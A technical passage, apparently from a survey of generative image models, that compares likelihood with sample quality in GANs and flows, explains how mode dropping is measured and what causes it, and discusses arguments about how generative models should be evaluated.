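Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, did the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and added a hybrid that trains on both objectives at once. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

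| Training objective | Inception Score (higher is better) | Bits per dimension (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.92 | 3.54 |
| Adversarial | 5.76 | 8.53 |
| Hybrid | 3.90 | 4.21 |

Five bits per dimension is about 10,600 nats per image. The table understates the conflict between likelihood and sample quality because its Inception Scores are the highest seen at any time during training, while its likelihoods come from the version that did best on validation likelihood. On MNIST, the adversarial model's best test log-likelihood was 1,604 nats, but the version with the best samples had one of −26,350 nats.

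In the Ermon Group's *Flow-GAN*, likelihood worsened steadily during adversarial training as the samples improved. A blog post about the work puts the final likelihoods at about 100 times worse than those from likelihood training on MNIST and 10,000 times worse on CIFAR-10. Likelihoods were as poor on training images as on validation images, which rules out simple memorising. Danihelka and colleagues also found that likelihoods on training and held-out images overlapped, but a separate critic, trained only for evaluation, placed their generated faces closer to the training set than to the test set under both objectives. Equal likelihoods on the two sets therefore don't exclude every kind of overfitting.

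Grover and colleagues compared the adversarial flow with the smoothed lookup table described earlier, which places a Gaussian on each training image. With a suitable width, the table beat the flow on both Inception Score and validation likelihood. The flow's lower Inception Score means little, because the table's samples are training images with some noise, but its lower likelihood is a more serious failure, since the table contains no information about images beyond the ones it stores.

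### Training on both objectives

The hybrid adds a likelihood term, with a weight λ, to the adversarial loss that the generator minimises:

adversarial loss − λ E[ log q(x) ]

On CIFAR-10 the hybrid was a compromise, but on MNIST it beat both pure methods. Its log-likelihood was 3,343 nats, against 3,335 for pure likelihood training, and its MODE score was 9.37, against 9.24 for pure adversarial training. The MODE score is a variant of the Inception Score that accounts for the label proportions in the training set. Danihelka and colleagues also combined the two objectives, in a shallow Real NVP. Its faces were more coherent than those from likelihood training alone, and its likelihood was not much worse. In these experiments, then, adding an adversarial loss didn't ruin likelihood when the objective also included a likelihood term.

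Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, brought a discriminator's loss to much stronger models. They start from a trained diffusion or autoregressive model and keep a frozen copy, q₀. The model being tuned, *q*, doubles as the discriminator, and the probability it gives to an image being real is

d(x) = σ( log q(x) − log q₀(x) )

where σ is the logistic function. It learns to tell real images from those that q₀ generates. Given unlimited capacity, the best possible discriminator of this form has *q* equal to the data distribution. The FID of EDM on CIFAR-10, with class labels, fell from 1.85 to 1.30. Continuing the original training brought no improvement.

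In practice, Zheng and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by β, typically between 0.01 and 0.1, because raw log-likelihoods are too large for the logistic function. This changes the optimum to one proportional to p · (p/q₀)^(1/β − 1). At β = 0.1, a region to which q₀ gave half its proper density would be overweighted by a factor of 2⁹, or 512, before normalisation. They train in short rounds and never reach this optimum. Their main results are FIDs, which don't measure likelihood. The likelihood may have worsened, since *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* reports a markedly worse likelihood for W-PCDM, a method that optimises FID explicitly.

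### Thin surfaces and missing modes

A generator can cover every mode in the right proportion and still have very poor likelihood. Poor likelihood therefore doesn't by itself show mode collapse, although Grover and colleagues took it as a sign of collapse in their adversarial flows.

Suppose the data have ten equally likely modes, and real images also contain faint grain. In one particular direction of pixel space, the grain has a standard deviation of one grey level. A model reproduces all of this correctly, except that it shrinks the grain in that one direction to a hundredth of a grey level. Nobody could see the difference. But the forward KL from a Gaussian of standard deviation *s* to one of standard deviation *t*, with the same mean, is

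ln(t/s) + s²/(2t²) − ½

which here comes to about 4,995 nats. Now take a model with the right grain that gives nine of the ten modes a probability of one in a million each. Its forward KL is about 10 nats, or 0.005 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image.

Making modes rare therefore can't plausibly account for a difference of 5 bits per dimension. A generator could lose that much by never coming near a mode, because the density there would come only from distant tails, or by producing output that is too thin. The Wasserstein distance hardly penalises thinness, since moving each image by about a grey level restores the missing grain. Danihelka and colleagues suggested that a more powerful critic might be needed to detect pixels that are too strongly correlated.

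Grover and colleagues' main evidence was the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to *z*. Its singular values are the factors by which the generator stretches or shrinks small steps in different directions. These values lay in a narrow range after likelihood training but were spread very widely after adversarial training, with many close to zero. On MNIST, the average log-determinant was −4,170 for the likelihood model and −15,588 for the adversarial one. Averaged over the 784 dimensions, the adversarial model shrank each direction by an extra factor of about two million. On CIFAR-10 the factor was about 19.

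Danihelka and colleagues found that their adversarial model had a low-rank Jacobian, a sign that its distribution was thin. The density it gave its own samples was another sign. Their negative log-density averaged −1.12 bits per dimension (negative because densities can exceed 1), compared with 4.35 for the likelihood model on its own samples. This average is the entropy of the model's output, so the adversarial model's output had about 16,800 bits less entropy per image. A generator that lost all but one in a million equally likely modes would lose only about 20 bits.

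This is good evidence that the surface is thin, but not much evidence about which modes it reaches, because the Jacobian describes the neighbourhood of one noise vector at a time. Odena (2018), in *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, found that a measure of how uneven the Jacobian's singular values are strongly predicts a GAN's Inception Score and FID. Those scores mix realism with variety, so the correlation doesn't isolate coverage either.

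Mapping real faces back to noise through the adversarially trained generator gives equally ambiguous results. The noise used for sampling has a standard deviation of 1 in every entry, but the noise vectors recovered from validation images had standard deviations of 3.95 and 8.96 in their first two entries. The sampler therefore rarely draws the vectors that correspond to real faces. Missing modes would have this effect, but so would samples that lie very close to a surface. If the generator shrinks a direction a hundredfold, an image one unit off the surface in that direction corresponds to a noise vector a hundred units away.

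Estimates with added noise are more useful here, because the noise hides the thinness and leaves the question of whether the surface passes near real images. Grover and colleagues computed them for the MNIST flows with the best samples:

| Log-likelihood on MNIST (nats) | Exact | Annealed importance sampling | Parzen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 3,288 | 2,584 | 167 |
| Adversarial training | −26,350 | 2,916 | 3 |
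| Hybrid | 3,122 | 2,703 | 206 |

The adversarial model ranks first by annealed importance sampling and last by the exact calculation. Grover and colleagues concluded that the estimate is misleading. It is certainly misleading as a substitute for the exact likelihood, and Danihelka and colleagues had also pointed out that a fixed amount of noise would conceal the problem. But the method tends to err low, so a high value is informative. If a whole class of digits had no generated images nearby, the average over test digits could hardly reach 2,916 nats. The adversarial flow's bad likelihood on MNIST therefore seems to come from the thinness of its distribution rather than from dropped modes, though some modes could still be rare.

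GAN-10 is different because it still turned 2s into other digits after Wu and colleagues added noise to thicken the surface its samples lie on. This is direct evidence of missing modes. The evidence is weaker for GAN-50, which reproduced the class and missed only some of the styles.

### Likelihood studies of later GANs

Several later methods give a GAN a usable density and discourage it from concentrating its output. Dieng, Ruiz and colleagues (2019), in *Prescribed Generative Adversarial Networks*, add noise to the generator's output during training and reward high entropy. They report less mode dropping and likelihoods closer to those of VAEs. Ben-Dov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Likelihood Estimation With One-Way Flows*, show that an adversarial method must maximise the generator's entropy if it optimises likelihood. Higher entropy counteracts both thin surfaces and missing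 modes, so we can't tell from an improvement which of them was the problem. *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (2021) nevertheless attributes an ordinary GAN's especially bad likelihood on CIFAR-10 to mode collapse.

Huang, Makhzani and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models*, replaced the single likelihood figure with a curve, noting that lossless compression scores for GANs can reach absurd values such as 10¹⁴ bits per dimension. The curve shows how much information about *z* is needed to reproduce a test image to within a given error. A single run of annealed importance sampling gives the whole curve, because each value of β corresponds to a point on it. VAEs reproduced MNIST digits more accurately than GANs with the same generator network when plenty of information was available. VAEs with many noise variables did worse when information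 was scarce, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the large share of their noise space that produces garbage. Adding noise variables to GANs did not carry this penalty. Turning a VAE into a noisy mixture preserved nearly all its likelihood but made it clearly worse at the low-information end of the curve.

The GANs in these experiments were small. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, tested much better ones. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has a better FID than the diffusion model DDPM++ (1.88 against 2.92) but a worse likelihood (7.27 bits per dimension against 2.99). BigGAN-DiffAug, an older GAN, has a much worse FID than StyleGAN-XL (8.7) but a slightly better likelihood (6.68). The GAN likelihoods include added noise and the DDPM++ likelihood does not, so comparing the two GANs is safer than comparing either with DDPM++.

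Friedman and Weiss also searched for the noise vector whose image came closest to a given picture. For pictures the GAN had generated, the search found a nearly identical image. For training pictures the error was about ten times larger, and for a photograph of a bird the search found a realistic image of a different bird. A StyleGAN-XL trained only on blue herons reproduced photographs of sports cars about as accurately as photographs of herons, but it kept the background and removed the car. It gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs of herons outside its training set.

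Friedman and Weiss argue that mode collapse is largely solved, and that modern GANs instead misrepresent almost every part of the distribution. The search results support the claim of a widespread misfit. They base their claim that no modes are missing on excellent FIDs. Their own measurements can't confirm it, because a surface that misses every individual photograph of a heron may still pass close to every kind of heron, or may leave some kinds out.

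## What GANs leave out, how it was counted, and why it happens

FID compares only means and covariances, so a low FID is weak evidence that a GAN covers its data. Several groups have therefore tried to measure directly what GANs omit. They counted duplicates and known modes, compared how often certain kinds of image or object appear, and trained classifiers only on generated images.

### Counting duplicates

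In a room of 23 people, the odds are slightly better than even that two share a birthday. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used this arithmetic to estimate how many different images a GAN can produce. Suppose a generator picks with equal probability from *N* images. A sample of *s* images contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/*N*, so

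P(no duplicate) ≈ exp( −s² / 2N )

If a generator produces *N* distinct outputs with equal probability, the chance that a batch of *s* samples contains no duplicate falls to one half when *s* is about 1.18√*N*. If half of all batches of 400 contain a duplicate, *N* is therefore about 115,000. Arora and Zhang simplified the rule to *N* ≈ *s*², which gives 160,000.

A GAN's output is continuous, so exact duplicates practically never occur. Arora and Zhang looked instead for images a person would call the same. They drew a batch, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and inspected those pairs by eye. A crude similarity measure can miss duplicates and make *N* look too large, so they treated their estimates as upper bounds.

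Their face data came from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of about 11,000 celebrities. DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN of the time, produced a duplicate in at least half of its batches of about 400. By the simplified rule, it could make about 160,000 different faces, fewer than it had trained on. ALI, a model that trains an encoder alongside the generator, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates, which suggests it could make a million. On CIFAR-10 they tested a Stacked GAN one class at a time. Duplicates appeared in batches of 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but only 50 for cars and frogs. This suggests the model could make about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 in the dataset. The duplicated images did not closely resemble any training image, so the model had not just memorised its data.

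Strictly, the test measures how likely two random samples are to match. If a generator devoted a tenth of its output to one image and spread the rest over billions, a batch of 20 would contain a duplicate about 61% of the time. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness would also be a failure. The test's reliance on human judgement is a bigger problem. A batch of 400 real CelebA photographs contains about seven pairs showing the same person, so the result depends on how strictly the judge separates duplicate images from different pictures of the same person. The test also didn't work on VAEs, because their faces were too blurry to compare. Finally, a GAN that never produced a face with glasses would still pass if it produced millions of different faces without them.

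### Counting known modes

Stacked MNIST is a dataset used to count the modes a GAN drops. Each image combines three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 equally likely modes. A classifier identifies the three digits in every generated image, and the researcher counts how many of the 1,000 combinations appear.

The count is lenient, since one sample is enough for a mode to count. Misread digits can also add modes that the model never produced. The classifier in *(α_D,α_G)-GANs* (2023) had 99.5% accuracy on single digits, so it would misread about 1.5% of triples, or 150 in a sample of 10,000. Researchers therefore usually also report the reverse KL between the model's frequencies and the uniform distribution. A model that used *k* modes equally and no others would have a reverse KL of ln(1000/*k*), so readers can convert any score into an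 equivalent number of equally used modes.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, compiled results for eleven models, including their own, R3GAN. The last column here applies the conversion to some of them:

| Model | Modes reached | Reverse KL | Equivalent number of equally used modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 99 | 3.40 | 33 |
| WGAN-GP | 959 | 0.73 | 482 |
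| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.42 | 657 |
| PacGAN | 992 | 0.28 | 756 |
| Adversarial score matching | 1,000 | 1.49 | 225 |
| PresGAN | 1,000 | 0.12 | 887 |
| R3GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 | 971 |

Adversarial score matching produces samples from every mode, but so unevenly that they have less effective variety than those from WGAN-GP, which misses 41 modes. Even a perfect model would have a reverse KL of about 0.02 in a sample of 25,000, so R3GAN's score is close to the best possible.

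The thousand modes are all combinations of only ten digits, so a generator that learns the ten digits and combines them freely covers every mode. One that loses a single digit in each channel covers only 729. The count also doesn't measure variety in handwriting.

### Comparing proportions

Photographs do not come with a list of modes. Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, made one by running k-means on the pixels of the training images, which divides them into 100, 200 or 300 bins. They assigned 20,000 generated images to the nearest bin centres and tested each bin for a difference between its share of the generated images, *b*, and its share of the training images, *a*:

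z = (a − b) / √( P(1 − P)(1/N₁ + 1/N₂) )

Here *P* is the bin's share of both sets combined, and N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the sets. The score is the fraction of bins that differ at the 5% significance level, so two samples from the same distribution should score about 0.05. These are results on CelebA:

| Source of images | 100 bins | 300 bins |
|---|---|---|
| Real test images | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.21 | 0.16 |
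| WGAN-GP | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DCGAN | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| VAE | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BEGAN | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The Gaussian mixture's samples were less sharp than the GANs' but matched the proportions much better. Its training started from a k-means clustering, which might have given it an advantage, but it still beat most of the GANs when Richardson and Weiss started it differently. Making the bins another way did not change the result.

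BEGAN's score of 0.94 means that 94% of the bins counted as different from the training data, not that BEGAN dropped 94% of the modes. With 200,000 training images and 20,000 samples, a bin that holds 1% of the data counts as different if its generated share is below about 0.85% or above 1.15%, so a mild distortion counts as much as a complete absence. The example images are better evidence of omission because they show that BEGAN greatly over-produced some types of face and failed to produce others.

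The VAE's score is surprising for a model trained on a bound on likelihood, and Richardson and Weiss describe it as mode collapse too. But because the bins are made from pixels, the score also depends on the images' appearance. When Richardson and Weiss ran the Gaussian mixture's samples through a network that added detail, the mixture's score rose from 0.21 to 0.34, although the underlying faces were the same. The VAE's blur may therefore account for part of its score.

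### Missing people and fences

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, compared the objects in real and generated scenes. They ran a segmentation network on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, labelling each pixel with one of 336 object classes, and measured the area each class covered. They summarised the differences as a single distance, using the FID formula with these areas in place of Inception features. For GANs trained on bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. WGAN-GP produced too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got those about right but still had too few doors, wardrobes and people.

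A low count could mean that a GAN leaves an object out, or that it draws the object too badly for the segmentation network to recognise. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the rare objects and searched for the closest image the GAN could make. Searching over the noise vector of a deep generator tends to get stuck, so they searched over the input to its later layers instead. Those layers can produce everything the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they can't produce an object, the whole generator can't either.

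In the reconstructions of church photographs, large human figures and fences were absent rather than distorted, and the rest of the scene looked normal, so a viewer would see nothing wrong. The search for each reconstruction started from an encoder's guess and stayed near it, so it could have missed a better match. However, it recovered the GAN's own images almost perfectly, which makes this less likely.

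### Training a classifier on generated images

If a model has learned the data distribution, its images should be as useful as real ones for training other systems. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a standard classifier on the result, and tested it on real photographs. The classifier's accuracy is the model's classification accuracy score. They compared BigGAN-deep, then among the best GANs, with VQ-VAE-2, which compresses images into discrete codes and trains an autoregressive model on the codes by likelihood:

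| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.09% | 2.47 |
| Real photographs compressed and restored by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.90% | 8.69 |
| VQ-VAE-2 samples | 54.83% | 38.05 |
| BigGAN-deep samples | 42.65% | 11.78 |

FID and the classification accuracy score rank the two models in opposite orders. The restored photographs suggest why FID is a poor guide here. They look almost the same as the originals and train a classifier nearly as well, yet BigGAN-deep achieved a better FID than theirs (7.42) at another sampling setting, where its accuracy score was only 39.07%. (The paper's abstract gives BigGAN-deep's losses as 27.9% for top-1 accuracy and 41.6% for top-5. These are relative falls, and the results table shows that they belong the other way round. Borji repeats the swapped figures.)

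The score can also be broken down by class. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised no real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. The one trained on VQ-VAE-2's images recognised some real images in every class, and was more accurate than the BigGAN-deep classifier in 87.6% of classes.

Both unrealistic images and a lack of variety can lower the score, so it doesn't measure dropped modes alone. A perfect score wouldn't prove that a model is good. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a model that memorised its training set would score as well as real data, and that a model that mixed good images with pure noise, like the noisy mixture of 2015, could too. Likelihood models also don't always score higher than GANs. On CIFAR-10, two GANs scored 71.87% and 76.35%, while the autoregressive PixelCNN scored 64.02%.

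The gap to real data has since narrowed. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reports 69.24% for a version of the diffusion model Imagen fine-tuned on ImageNet.

### The generator's loss as a cause

One explanation for dropped modes starts from a change to the generator's loss. In the original GAN, the generator minimises the average of log(1 − D), where D is the probability the discriminator gives to a generated image being real. When the discriminator confidently rejects every generated image, this loss is almost flat and the generator stops learning, so most practitioners minimise the average of −log D instead.

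Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out what the replacement does when the discriminator is perfect, so that D = p/(p + q). The loss then splits into two terms:

−log D = log(q/p) − log(1 − D)

The average of the first term over generated images is the reverse KL. The second term contributes the gradient of the original loss with its sign reversed, and the original loss follows twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). The generator therefore moves down the slope of

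KL(q ‖ p) − 2 JSD(p, q)

The JSD is symmetric and can't exceed ln 2, so Arjovsky and Bottou concluded that the loss, like reverse KL, penalizes dropped modes only lightly. They also thought the minus sign in front of the JSD looked like a fault, since it pushes the model's distribution away from the data.

The minus sign is less harmful than it looks. If *m* is an equal mixture of *p* and *q*, the expression equals 2 KL(m ‖ p), which is never negative and reaches zero only when the model matches the data. For a model that evenly covers some of ten equal modes, the loss is 0.52 with three modes, 0.26 with five and 0.03 with nine. Adding a mode always lowers the loss, but adding the last one lowers it by only 0.03, less than half the 0.07 reduction under the original loss.

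*Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) makes a similar comparison using gradients. The part of the generator's update that depends on the data has a weight of log(m/p) under the common loss and log(q/m) under the original. Where the model has a hundredth of the density it should have, the weights are −0.68 and −3.92. As the model's density falls toward zero, the first weight never goes below −0.69, while the second has no lower limit. The original loss is therefore better at finding missing modes, provided its gradient doesn't vanish.

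These results assume a perfect discriminator and access to the true data distribution. Li and Malik point out that training uses a finite set of examples, and that the JSD between such a set and any continuous model is always ln 2, its maximum. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that even with unlimited data, the JSD is ln 2 whenever real and generated images lie on thin surfaces that don't line up, however close together the surfaces are. In such cases a perfect discriminator gives the generator no useful direction. Training works because real discriminators are imperfect, and the theorem is less informative about those.

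### Goodfellow's objection

By 2016, Goodfellow no longer believed that the choice of divergence explained why GANs behave differently from VAEs. Reverse KL favours covering as many modes as the model can, yet GANs often produce fewer than their networks could represent. GANs trained to minimise approximations of other divergences, including forward KL, still produced sharp samples from few modes. He concluded that GANs drop modes because of a defect in the training procedure.

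The forward-KL experiment is good evidence that the choice of divergence isn't to blame for dropped modes, but it doesn't show that maximum likelihood itself drops them. In ordinary likelihood training every real example contributes to the gradient, whereas in the GAN version the generator learns only from its own samples. Its loss is the average of −½ D/(1 − D) over those samples, so a mode with no samples contributes nothing. Goodfellow noted that a tiny number of samples supplies almost all of this loss's gradient. The choice of divergence may therefore matter less than which samples are used to estimate it. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the small generator lost many of the handwritten 2s when trained as a GAN but none when trained as a VAE, which fits this reading.

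### Discriminators that are too small

A generator can correct only the omissions that the discriminator detects. In 2017 Arora, Ge and colleagues proved that when the discriminator has *n* parameters, the training objective can be within ε of its optimum even if the generator produces only about n log n/ε² different images. On any one test, a modest random sample of images matches the whole distribution to within ε. A network with *n* parameters can perform only a limited number of substantially different tests, so a somewhat larger sample matches the distribution on all of them at once. If a generator produced only the images in that sample, the discriminator would not detect what was missing. Those images need not come from the training set.

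The theorem shows that such a solution exists but doesn't show that training finds it. Arora and Zhang therefore trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes and kept the other settings fixed. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off. They called this a crude first test. A larger discriminator also changes how training proceeds.

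ALI's greater variety had suggested that adding an encoder might help. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a later version of the work, *Do GANs learn the distribution?* by Arora, Risteski and Zhang, proves that an objective with an encoder can also be nearly optimal for a generator with few distinct outputs. However, Bai and colleagues showed in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) that a discriminator suited to the family of generators can in principle ensure diversity with a manageable number of examples, so the discriminator's design matters as well as its size.

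Limited capacity can't be the only cause, because discriminators often detect a difference that the generator fails to remove. In *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020), GANs learned simple mixtures of three Gaussians imperfectly even though their discriminators could tell real from generated data. Adding more generators and discriminators helped more than making each network more complex. But adding networks doesn't always help. In Arora and Zhang's test, a mixture of three DCGANs produced duplicate faces at the same batch size as a single DCGAN.

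### Training dynamics

In theory, the generator should be optimized against a discriminator that always responds optimally to it. If the order is reversed and the generator responds to a fixed discriminator, it does best by mapping every noise vector to the one image that the discriminator rates most realistic. Goodfellow observed that ordinary GAN training, which updates both networks by gradient steps, does not clearly favour the first order over the second.

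As a result, training may never settle. In one experiment he describes, a GAN trained on several clusters of points produced one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject it. The same thing happens in a much simpler game, where one player picks *x* to make *xy* small and the other picks *y* to make it large. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0, but if both players follow their gradients continuously, they circle it for ever. "Unrolled" GANs address this by letting the generator's update take account of the discriminator's next few steps. Unrolling ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced mode dropping.

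Training settings also affect coverage, even when the loss function and the size of the discriminator stay the same. *(α_D,α_G)-GANs* repeated each stacked-digit experiment with 100 random seeds and found that coverage in ordinary GANs got worse with higher learning rates or longer training.

The most informative comparison comes from the work on R3GAN. An ordinary discriminator judges real and generated images separately, so the generator may only need to push all its samples just past a single boundary. R3GAN uses a paired loss, proposed in 2018, which compares the discriminator's output for each generated image with its output for a real one. Earlier theory had shown that the ordinary loss has many poor local minima where modes are missing and that the paired loss has none. That doesn't guarantee success, and Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the paired loss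 can fail to converge. They added penalties on the discriminator's slope at real images (R₁) and at generated images (R₂), then trained the same small networks on stacked digits:

| Loss | Modes reached | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, R₁ only | training diverged | – |
| Paired, R₁ only | training diverged | – |
| Ordinary, R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |

The ordinary GAN trained stably with both penalties but still missed 307 modes, so instability alone doesn't explain mode dropping. The discriminator was also large enough, because the same network sufficed for all 1,000 modes under the paired loss. The form of the loss made the difference in this experiment, though not in the way the argument about KL directions would suggest.

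### Coverage in recent GANs

Mode dropping is no longer a general feature of GANs on stacked digits. On other datasets, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues estimated recall from nearest neighbours in feature space, where higher recall means better coverage. On CIFAR-10, R3GAN reached 0.57 and StyleGAN-XL 0.47, although StyleGAN-XL had a slightly better FID (1.85 against 1.96). On 256-pixel faces, R3GAN reached 0.49 and StyleGAN2 0.43. On 64-pixel ImageNet, R3GAN's 0.59 was well above BigGAN-deep's 0.48 but a little below the 0.63 or so that many diffusion models reach.

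The best recent GANs cover nearly as much as diffusion models on small images, at least by this measure. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on higher-resolution ImageNet or on generating images from text, where the data are far more varied. Researchers are also still studying loss of variety within modes, which stacked-digit counts don't measure, as in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*.

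## The argument that sample quality lost its meaning

DCGAN generated only 99 of the 1,000 stacked-digit combinations, yet a page of its samples could still look good. In 2018 Li and Malik argued that good samples had once been sound evidence that a model had learned its data, but stopped being so when researchers adopted training objectives that allow a model to leave data out.

### Fixed recall, then unknown recall

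Li and Malik's argument begins with maximum likelihood, which maximises a product of densities. A single very low density greatly reduces this product, so they infer that maximum likelihood effectively rules out mode dropping and guarantees full recall. Models with the same recall can differ only in precision, which people can judge by looking at samples, so better samples meant a better model. In Li and Malik's view, this explains why sample quality used to go together with log-likelihood.

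A GAN's objective gives no such guarantee. The generator can leave out some examples, and its designer has no control over which ones or how many. Each model has a precision-recall frontier, the best precision it can reach at each level of recall. Higher precision can then come from moving along a model's frontier, which gives up recall, or from a new model whose frontier lies further out, and only the second is an improvement in modelling.

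Suppose a weak model's frontier has precision 1 − 0.5*r* at recall *r*, and a strong model's has 1 − 0.2*r*:

| Recall | Precision of the weak model | Precision of the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

At full recall, a viewer comparing samples would correctly prefer the strong model. In a sheet of 64 images, about 32 are bad from the weak model and 13 from the strong one. But if the weak model abandons 70% of the data, its sheet has only about 10 bad images, so a viewer would prefer it to the strong model at full recall. Abandoning that data raises the share of good samples from 0.50 to 0.85, whereas switching to the strong model raises it only to 0.80. Li and Malik (2018) warn of this case in a companion paper, *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*.

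Real frontiers may also cross, and then the better model depends on how much recall the user needs. Even at full recall, better samples need not improve the likelihood noticeably. The noisy mixture of 2015 covers everything its good component covers, and replacing its 99% of noise with good samples would raise its log-likelihood by at most 4.61 nats.

### The small cost of neglect

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* gives the premise about recall in a careful form: minimising forward KL forces a model to assign some probability wherever the data have support. That is correct, but the amount can be tiny. Suppose a mode holds 0.01 of the data, and a model gives it 0.0001 and spreads the difference over everything else in proportion. The average log-likelihood falls by

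0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.0001) − 0.99 × ln(0.9999 / 0.99) ≈ 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036 nats

The first term is the loss on the neglected mode, and the second is the small gain on all the other examples. For a CIFAR-10 image, 0.036 nats is about 0.00002 bits per dimension. The VAE and the GAN that Wu and colleagues trained with the same larger network differed by 364 nats, and the likelihood-trained and adversarial flows differed by thousands of nats.

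Neglecting the mode lowers the total log-likelihood of the 50,000 training images by about 1,800 nats, which shrinks the product of their densities by a factor of e^1,800. That factor makes the loss look worse than it is, because a gain of 0.037 nats on each of the other images would offset it. If neglecting the mode frees enough of the network's capacity to achieve that gain, maximum likelihood favours neglecting it.

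The log-likelihood is minus infinity only if the model assigns an example a probability of exactly zero, and a model that adds Gaussian noise to its output never does. The guarantee also covers only the training examples, not the data distribution. A mode that makes up one image in 100,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from a training set of 50,000 images.

Experiments with likelihood-trained models give mixed support to the premise. VAE-10 kept the handwritten 2s that GAN-10 lost. *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026), a study of simulations of the strong nuclear force, trained a model by maximum likelihood on data with two separate modes. The model recovered both modes but falsely placed probability in the region connecting them.

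*On the Generalization Properties of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that when the two modes of a Gaussian mixture were 6 units apart, a diffusion model first learned both, but the fit worsened later in training. When they were 30 units apart, the model ended up with only one mode almost every time. A distribution that omits a distant mode has a likelihood far below the maximum, so the failure probably comes from the training process rather than the objective.

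Language models give rare text too little probability, which is milder than dropping it entirely. Text has a long tail of sequences that are individually improbable but together make up much of the language. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that LSTMs and Transformers, two common types of network, systematically underestimate the probability of sequences from the language they are trained on, especially rare ones.

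So samples were a safer basis for comparing likelihood-trained models than for comparing GANs, but recall was never really fixed.

### A change of goal

Li and Malik also describe how the evaluation of generative models changed. Researchers used to measure models by log-likelihood, or a lower bound on it, and printed samples to illustrate the result. Later models had no easily computed bound, so researchers estimated the likelihood instead. These estimates were unreliable in high dimensions, so researchers used samples to check them. Once models could drop modes, the estimates and the samples began to conflict, and researchers increasingly relied on the samples. According to Li and Malik, researchers had changed their aim, largely without noticing, from learning the distribution to making visually pleasing images. Li and Malik thought the new aim worthwhile, but insisted that nobody could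 claim to have modelled natural images without producing realistic samples at full recall, which might be far harder than producing them at some unknown recall.

This fits the history of GANs fairly well, but Li and Malik exaggerate when they call sample quality the only remaining measure. FID, introduced in 2017, gets worse when a model loses variety, and Sajjadi and colleagues published their precision-recall curves in 2018. Work on likelihood also continued. At least one researcher had noticed the change of aim and recommended it.

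Huszár argued in *How to Train your Generative Models?* (2015) that the training objective should match how people will use the model. His argument covered models whose output goes straight to a human audience, such as systems for speech, captions or translation, but not uses like compression and denoising. He observed that maximum likelihood tends to overgeneralise when data is limited and the model family is imperfect, and he preferred reverse KL. The false bridge in the physics study is an example of this overgeneralisation.

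His derivation assumes that an output seems worse the more it surprises the viewer, and that the viewer's expectations match the data distribution *p*. The average surprise is then −E[log p(x)], taken over the model's output. A model could minimise this by always producing the single most probable output, so Huszár adds a reward for the entropy H(q) of the output:

KL(q ‖ p) = −E[ log p(x) ] − H(q)

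By this standard Model B beats Model A, and most viewers would agree.

Neither assumption is safe, though. In Theis's coin example, the least surprising sequence is all heads, which looks like a bug. The entropy term is also hard to justify by what a viewer sees. If it had a weight λ, the best model would be proportional to p^(1/λ), so it would match the data distribution only at λ = 1. Someone who sees one output at a time would hardly object to a λ near zero, so Huszár's objective rewards more variety than his argument about viewers can support.

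Huszár thought GANs made good images because the Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between forward and reverse KL. He also described a family of divergences that runs from one to the other. A biased coin decides whether the discriminator sees a real or a generated image, and each divergence measures how much the image reveals about the toss. If nearly all the images are generated, minimising the divergence resembles maximum likelihood, and if nearly all are real, it resembles minimising reverse KL. Goodfellow came to doubt that the divergence explains how GANs behave. In *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, Poole (2016) traced their dropped modes to a practical loss that resembles reverse KL.

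### Divergences from a finite training set

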